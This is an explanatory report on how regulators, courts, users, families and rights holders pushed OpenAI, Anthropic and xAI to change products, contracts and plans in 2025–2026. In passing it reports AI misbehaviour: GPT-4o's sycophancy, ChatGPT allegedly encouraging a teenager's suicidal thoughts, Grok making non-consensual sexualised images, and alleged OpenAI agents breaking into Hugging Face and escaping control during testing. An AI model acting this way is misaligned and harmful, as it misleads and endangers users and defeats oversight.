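Obsolete called the result a relative win on governance but "an enormous loss on the profit caps". Under the old terms, if AGI had made OpenAI vastly profitable, most of that wealth could have gone to the charity. The new company does not cap shareholders' returns. In compensation, the nonprofit received the right to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners feared that this would give the nonprofit, whose committee can stop a release, a reason to favour speed over caution.

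The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. OpenAI's old arrangement with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, had excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use. The nonprofit could therefore have chosen not to sell AGI if it judged that best for humanity. In its November statement, Not For Private Gain called the loss "poignant" but recognised that such a right would have been difficult to combine with selling shares to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first.

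Other critics doubted that the nonprofit would use the powers it had kept. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days, which suggests that directors can have a legal power and still be unable to use it. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also thought the company could end up making the decisions.

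Their main worry was that the same people sat on both boards. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also served on the company's board. A director who approved a launch in one meeting might have to review its safety in another. California required training on these conflicting duties, but the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers would provide it. Shareholders can also dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Investors might therefore remove a director they found too cautious, even if the nonprofit supported that director.

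OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, whose work had helped inspire the companies' safety frameworks. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal, called the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. But Christiano was a stronger choice than the agreement required, since OpenAI could have appointed someone who knew little about AI safety. It picked one of the field's best-known researchers while its safety record was under heavy criticism.

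### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

The attorneys general had a year to review a plan that OpenAI had not yet carried out. In June 2026 federal officials acted much faster, against products already on sale. Their dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer are harder to reconstruct because they published no agreement comparable to California's.

President Trump issued an executive order that month calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

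Export controls restrict which goods and technologies can go to foreigners. Smillie reports that the department banned foreign access to the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to disable them. American export law can treat giving a foreign citizen access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality.

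The department lifted the restrictions in late June, after weeks of talks in which Anthropic created extra cybersecurity safeguards. The sequence is good evidence that the officials caused this change. Anthropic had put the models on sale without the extra safeguards, presumably because it thought its existing ones were adequate, and it added them while it couldn't sell its best products. Losing almost three weeks of sales puts the case on the top step of the scale of responses, although Anthropic had no choice about withdrawing the models.

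The safeguards concerned cybersecurity, but the public does not know how much safer they made the models. Officials may have found a serious weakness, or they may have wanted Anthropic to do something visible before they lifted the ban. Concern about hacking may not have been the only motive, since the government's relations with Anthropic were poor that year. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in a dispute over military uses of its models.

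### The reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, without a formal ban. It first released the models only to selected partners, then made them public on 9 July after receiving what it called a green light from the government. Altman said he had spent the preceding weeks in a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These talks led to "many changes", which he did not specify.

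The timing suggests that OpenAI cooperated partly to avoid a forced withdrawal. The department it was negotiating with had just made a competitor withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had reason to expect similar treatment if it refused. The department's legal power put pressure on OpenAI even if officials never mentioned a penalty. OpenAI may also have welcomed the testing, because a release that led to a major cyberattack would have damaged its business. Altman told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

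The two sides may have discussed more than safety. Reports claimed that OpenAI offered the government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Altman said the reports contained many inaccuracies, but he didn't give his own account. When negotiations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company won approval by making its model safer or by offering officials something else they wanted.

The government later reviewed Astra, whose hacking abilities OpenAI rated "critical" under its safety framework, a level no earlier model had reached. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman confirmed the review and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He called it productive and thought that working closely with government safety institutes in America, Britain and other countries would become more important. He did not say whether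 officials asked for changes to Astra.

Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for these reviews. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without the framework, the public can't know which models qualify for a review, what officials test, or what would lead them to object. A company that hasn't been through a review may not know either.

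The staged release is better evidence of official influence than Altman's unspecified changes, because outsiders could see that most customers had to wait. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could attack computer networks would help criminals. But officials could publish the general standards for a review, or the number of changes they requested, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

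### Is this a licensing system?

The Lawfare analysis called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. The administration says participation is voluntary, which is correct as a matter of law because the June order doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

However, for the largest American companies, the arrangement seems to work much like a licence. The Commerce Department showed with Anthropic that it could take a model off the market within days without a licensing law, and a developer deciding whether to refuse a review would have to consider that. OpenAI waited for approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, and Altman's "of course" suggests that he did not seriously consider refusing a review of Astra.

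This informal system differs from ordinary licensing, in which a drug company, for example, applies to a known agency under published rules and can challenge a refusal. Officials can respond quickly to an unexpected danger, which may be useful when models improve every few months. But they can also more easily favour a friendly company or punish a critic, since nobody outside can compare how they treated two similar models.

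The available cases don't establish how widely the system applies, because they involve two companies that had both already promised to let governments test their models. A refusal would be more revealing, because it would show whether officials respond with another ban. It is also unclear how officials would deal with a model whose weights anyone can download, since a developer can't withdraw it once people have copies.

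### State direction in China

China has a more formal system, but outsiders know much less about how developers respond to it. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of that month, after the government approved it. Officials may also influence technical choices. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's, and that trouble training on Huawei's chips had delayed its next model. If so, the Chinese state changed an expensive decision at a leading developer. But the report relied on unnamed sources, and there are no published agreements, court filings or leaked emails like those available for OpenAI.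 Outsiders rarely learn what a company had to change to get approval, or whether its leaders argued. The approval rules were also written largely to control what chatbots say, so obeying them reveals little about whether a company would delay a dangerous model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's agreement with OpenAI did not stop California from suing the company a year later, on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state began investigating after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

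The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from experimental models, testing them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and misleading the public about how closely it supervised them. It also says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

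The complaint also suggests that the 2025 agreement had not given the state all the information it wanted. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. The state accuses it of refusing to provide details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The promise may not have been specific enough to cover every failed test, and OpenAI might reasonably have wanted to protect details that would help hackers. But if the allegation is accurate, even a developer with a binding agreement was slow to reveal its failures to the official who supervised it.

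Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses generally, so developers that were never charities could face similar suits. California is asking for financial penalties and a court order, which could require OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors experimental models. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing such models, so a federal review in the last 30 days before release might have come too late to prevent it.

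## When have users, families and rights holders changed a product?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, users, a bereaved family, film studios and foreign regulators objected to products that OpenAI or xAI had already released. In each of the best-known disputes, the company changed the product within five weeks. Customers once got OpenAI to reverse a decision in a day, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year on its restructuring.

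### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. Users on X and Reddit soon began trying to provoke sycophantic replies. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. VentureBeat (2025) reported that AI experts and former executives were also worried.

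By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, three days after it finished releasing the new one.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI says it was watching both user feedback and internal signals that weekend, so the public reaction may not have been the only reason it withdrew the update. Still, it did so only after the public had seen the results, despite its testers' earlier doubts.

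The rollback was a change to a product, the third step on the scale. OpenAI also changed its written policy, promising to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. The restored version was better, but the Journal reported it was still sycophantic.

Users' own ratings had helped cause the behaviour they complained about in April 2025. OpenAI had started training the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to reward agreement.

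### One day to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and started removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was "no deprecation period at all". Complaints filled a Reddit session where Altman and his colleagues were answering questions. On 8 August, Altman wrote there that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

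OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is one of the clearest cases of outside influence. The company had designed GPT-5 partly so that people wouldn't have to choose a model, but it gave up part of that plan within about a day, although no court or regulator had asked it to. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that customers were cancelling their subscriptions. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, which suggests that lost revenue mattered, but it may also have wanted to avoid the much higher cost of running an old model for hundreds of millions of free users.

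*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what the typical subscriber thought.

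Altman was uneasy about agreeing to bring back GPT-4o. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* quotes a post in which he called people's attachment to particular models "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

### The Raine lawsuit and protections for teenagers

Two weeks later OpenAI faced pressure in the opposite direction. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. They also alleged that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

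On the day the Raines sued, after the first news reports, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Tech Policy Press noted. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month. They arrived on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice and memory. Linked accounts get less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, though OpenAI warns that a determined user can get around the limits. If the system detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parents.

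OpenAI said it had begun this work earlier in the year. Eadicicco reported for CNN that the company had mentioned parental controls before but first gave a date for them on 2 September. The lawsuit therefore probably affected the timetable more than the decision to introduce them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could still have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, also raised concerns. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that they met OpenAI's lawyers in the week of the 2 September announcement and sent a letter on 5 September about their "serious concerns" for children. The letter came too late to have influenced the deadline, but the meeting may have come early enough. OpenAI said both officials had helped inform the controls. By 23 September, California's attorney general, Bonta, was "encouraged" after talking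 to Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

The parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts. OpenAI tried to reach other teenagers with software that estimates a user's age and applies the teenage settings automatically. It had introduced this software in most markets by January 2026.

Neither measure ended the lawsuits. In November 2025 lawyers sued on behalf of six adults and another teenager, and four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). A year later a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, months after the parental controls appeared. His father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT, so they had little reason to look for them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese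 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter law on defective products.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble claims that Meta settled in August over teenagers and social media.

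### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway

In the September announcement, OpenAI also said it would move some sensitive conversations to a slower, more careful model, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in late September that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat about an emotional topic. This put the families' wishes in direct conflict with those of users who had fought to keep GPT-4o, because those users could now lose it during the conversations they valued most.

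They took their complaints to Altman in a live question session in late October, where questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for now.

That promise lasted about three months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days was hardly "plenty of notice", although it was more than users got the previous August. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons in *Retiring GPT-4o*: newer models had more of the warmth that people had missed, with settings to adjust it, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

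The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand for GPT-4o. It is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom could not use the model because they did not pay. Those who did pay had to select it again for every new chat. Even so, that share could have meant hundreds of thousands of people a day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but OpenAI did not change its decision.

OpenAI's public notice did not mention a third reason. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Lawyers for the families said their lawsuits, 13 of which a judge had just combined, had pushed the company to act. The lawsuits probably mattered, because they made the model expensive to keep. But falling use had also made it easier to remove, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

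### Were users asking for something harmful?

Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the families, said in *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that GPT-4o had harmed scores of people. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, and most involved GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems, because the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, by Wu's count, and would appear in many of the cases even if it were no worse than other models.

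Some users believed GPT-4o had helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Others wanted it for fiction or business. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, argued that a chatbot should be careful with life advice, but that people who already depend on it may suffer if that advice suddenly stops.

It is also unclear whether the later models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across several generations of GPT models and rejected it. People may have been missing a familiar style, or the model's readiness to agree with them.

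Users who demanded GPT-4o's return were therefore partly asking for the quality that critics thought dangerous. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, said the model's sycophancy "kept a lot of people glued to it". A company can't solve this by listening to its users more closely, because someone whose delusion the model is feeding may give it a thumbs-up instead of complaining. In the Raine case, the complaint came from the user's parents after he had died.

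### Sora 2 and the people who own characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Studios that didn't want their characters in it had to opt out, and within hours users were posting videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. On 3 October Altman wrote that OpenAI would give rights holders more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule that already covered the faces of living people.

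The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action" on 6 October. That was three days after Altman's post, so the statement can't have caused the change, though it may have helped make OpenAI follow through. Studios and talent agencies had known about the opt-out rule before the launch, and Altman said rights holders had given him feedback. OpenAI also had good reason to fear a lawsuit, because Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney in June. The pressure seems to have come from companies that could afford to sue, and they needed a public campaign less than ChatGPT's subscribers did.

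Relatives of dead celebrities had a harder time, because OpenAI required a living person's consent to use their face but allowed videos of historical figures. In early October Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. On 16 October OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. jointly announced that Sora would no longer depict King, after users made disrespectful videos of him. OpenAI also said that the representatives or estates of other historical figures could ask it to exclude those figures.

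In both cases OpenAI changed its written policy and then the product, but it treated studios and families differently. It promised studios that it would move towards asking permission first, while the families of the dead still had to find out about the videos and object. The studios also had characters to license, and in December Disney agreed to license more than 200 of them for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. There was little time to see how well any of these rules worked, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app.

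### Grok's sexualised images

xAI was slower to act on a more serious complaint. In late December 2025 its chatbot Grok gained a feature that let people on X, Musk's social network, edit images that others had posted. Many used it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing without their consent, and some did this to pictures of children. Women complained publicly over the holidays, while Musk joked about the bikini pictures.

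Governments began to act on 2 January 2026, when India gave X 72 hours to deal with the images and French ministers reported them to prosecutors. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this was insulting because it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia followed. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Bonta opened one in California on 14 January. Later that day X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

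The order of events suggests that regulators mattered most. The women's complaints and the press coverage came first and brought little change, although officials might not have noticed the problem without them. The first restriction cost xAI almost nothing and may even have increased subscriptions. xAI imposed the stronger one after two countries blocked the product and a regulator with the power to impose large fines opened a case.

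xAI had changed its product, but not completely. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, including some where they had told it that the person did not consent. Musk's company had mostly stopped the images from appearing in public on X, where they embarrassed it, and had done less about what Grok would make in private.

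### Why products change faster than plans

These responses took between one day and five weeks. The table compares them with two requests about the pace of AI development.

| Request | Starting point | Response | Time taken | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the flattering update | Release completed, 25 April 2025 | OpenAI began the rollback | 3 days | Product |
| Bring back GPT-4o | Removal, 7 August 2025 | Altman agreed | 1 day | Product |
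| Protect teenagers | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls | 34 days | Product |
| Protect copyrighted characters | Sora 2 launch, 30 September 2025 | Altman promised more control | 3 days | Policy, then product |
| Stop videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | Sora 2 launch, 30 September 2025 | OpenAI blocked them | 16 days | Product |
| Stop Grok undressing people | First government action, 2 January 2026 | xAI restricted editing for everyone | 12 days | Product |
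| Pause training for six months | Open letter, 22 March 2023 | No developer agreed | None | None |
| Promise to halt if rivals do | Hunger strike, September 2025 | Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause | About 4 months | Words |

The comparison makes the companies look somewhat more responsive than they are, because disputes often become famous when they end in a concession. The petitions of February 2026 failed, and many smaller complaints about ChatGPT have presumably had no effect. But the gap is too large for this selection effect to explain all of it, and the requests also differ in several ways that matter to a chief executive.

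Changing a product usually takes little work. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o in April and the whole model in August, so it could restore them without training anything. The parental controls took longest partly because engineers had to build them. Product changes are also easy to undo, as OpenAI showed when it removed GPT-4o a second time. A six-month pause in training is harder to undo, because the company loses that time even if it restarts.

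An executive can also count cancelled subscriptions the next morning, but may never know whether a pause prevented a disaster. Subscribers again threatened to cancel in 2026, over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The largest difference is probably the effect of competition. If a company refuses to change a product its users dislike, a rival gains. One post in Lai's sample reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." A rival also gains if the company agrees to a pause that campaigners have asked for. Competition therefore makes leaders answer customers quickly, and it is also the reason they give for not slowing down.

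GPT-4o's remaining supporters have since moved to a harder kind of request. In October 2026 one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. He complained that OpenAI considered the model too old to keep but too valuable to release. OpenAI could not reverse the release, which would let rivals study its work for free and end the company's control over a model it had found hard to control.

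Another group has asked for something much easier to grant. OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a Change.org petition, asks the company to keep the mode alongside its replacement. OpenAI could reverse this concession later and would give nothing to a competitor by making it, so its answer will depend mostly on how many paying customers it thinks would leave.

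## Who gave way over military uses of AI?

In early 2026, many of OpenAI's customers threatened to leave over its contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the government blacklisted it. OpenAI signed the contract and amended it within days. Google signed about two months later, although its employees had made it give up a military project in 2018. The government was also an outsider in all three cases, and it had far more power over the companies than any campaigner.

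### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were already looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in weapons that could decide to strike a target without direct human oversight. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing partly on emails between the two sides.

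In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

At first both sides relied on persuasion. Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could infer about Americans from scattered data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

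Hegseth turned to pressure at a meeting on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

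Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also applied the supply-chain label to Anthropic, which Congress had created to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the move was almost unprecedented, because officials normally used the label against opponents such as China.

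### Why the label survived a court defeat

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), one case concerned a statute on military procurement and the other a statute on supply-chain security. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March. She made that decision permanent on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's warning.

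The officials' own conduct also weakened their case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company and did not really fear sabotage. She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors by June.

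The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's purchases during an active military conflict.

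The August ruling changed less than Anthropic had hoped because that second label was still in force. About a week later, Michael wrote, "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He said the designation applied to the Pentagon and the defence industry.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden had appointed Lin, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson,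 was also a Republican appointee, so the split isn't simply partisan. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other government contractors unsure what could get them blacklisted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and supply chain, while Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and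 the requirement that contractors cut all ties with the company. The Commerce Department's June export controls on Anthropic's models were a separate action.

### What OpenAI signed and then changed

On 27 February, while Trump and Hegseth were cutting Anthropic off, Altman told OpenAI's staff that a deal with the Pentagon was close. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he announced the deal that night. Earlier that week, he had publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions.

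OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected, but said it had protected the same limits in other ways. The contract cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, so they would not be installed on drones or aircraft, and its software would refuse requests that crossed those limits. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

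Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that this was safer than Anthropic's approach because usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". She had a point, since Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means to enforce its restrictions. But OpenAI's legal protections also had a gap. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes posts on X in which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". He thought the contract seemed to bind officials to current interpretations of surveillance law, but nobody outside could be sure because OpenAI had published only part of it.

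The criticism from inside OpenAI was unusually public. Before the deal, many employees had joined colleagues at Google in signing an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human intentions, called the extra terms "window dressing". On 28 February Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed", and within days he told staff that OpenAI was amending it. He wrote in his memo that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

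| Subject | Terms announced on 27–28 February | Changes announced by 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | References to existing laws and policies | An explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
| Location and fitness data bought from companies | No specific limit | Explicit restrictions |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | No announced exclusion | No use without a separate change to the contract |
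| Autonomous weapons | References to existing policies, and use only in the cloud | No announced change |

Bullock called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement, but pointed out that they did not address autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for dispute, because an agency could collect information about Americans while looking for something else. Some employees and independent analysts wanted outside lawyers to read the whole contract, but OpenAI said it could not publish the contract because it covered a classified system.

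### Did the boycott move OpenAI?

Customers protested over the same weekend. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States were 295 per cent higher on 28 February than the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store for the first time. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign begun weeks earlier over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part.

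These figures don't show how much money OpenAI lost. Sensor Tower measured a one-day change in removals, and someone can delete an app without cancelling a subscription. QuitGPT's total was its own count, and it included people who had only signed up on its website or shared its message.

The timing and Altman's embarrassing admission are good evidence that the backlash caused the amendment. The evidence is less clear on whether customers or employees mattered more. Altman explained the change in a memo to staff, and Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were meant to calm employees. The new terms on purchased data also addressed a specific question that critics had put to OpenAI's executives, which suggests that detailed arguments helped shape the changes. Together, customers, employees and critics got OpenAI to change the contract, the third step on the scale, but it kept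 the deal.

The Pentagon also had to consent to the amendment, and it agreed to explicit limits on surveillance with OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own. The two sets of terms may have differed in ways the public cannot see, and OpenAI had conceded the general principle of lawful use. But an OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts, which fits Lin's later finding that they were punishing him for criticism.

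Altman had defended the rushed deal as an attempt to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry. He publicly urged officials to reverse their decision on Anthropic, but Hegseth formally confirmed the label a few days later.

### Google's reversal

Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to help the military analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. That year it also published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

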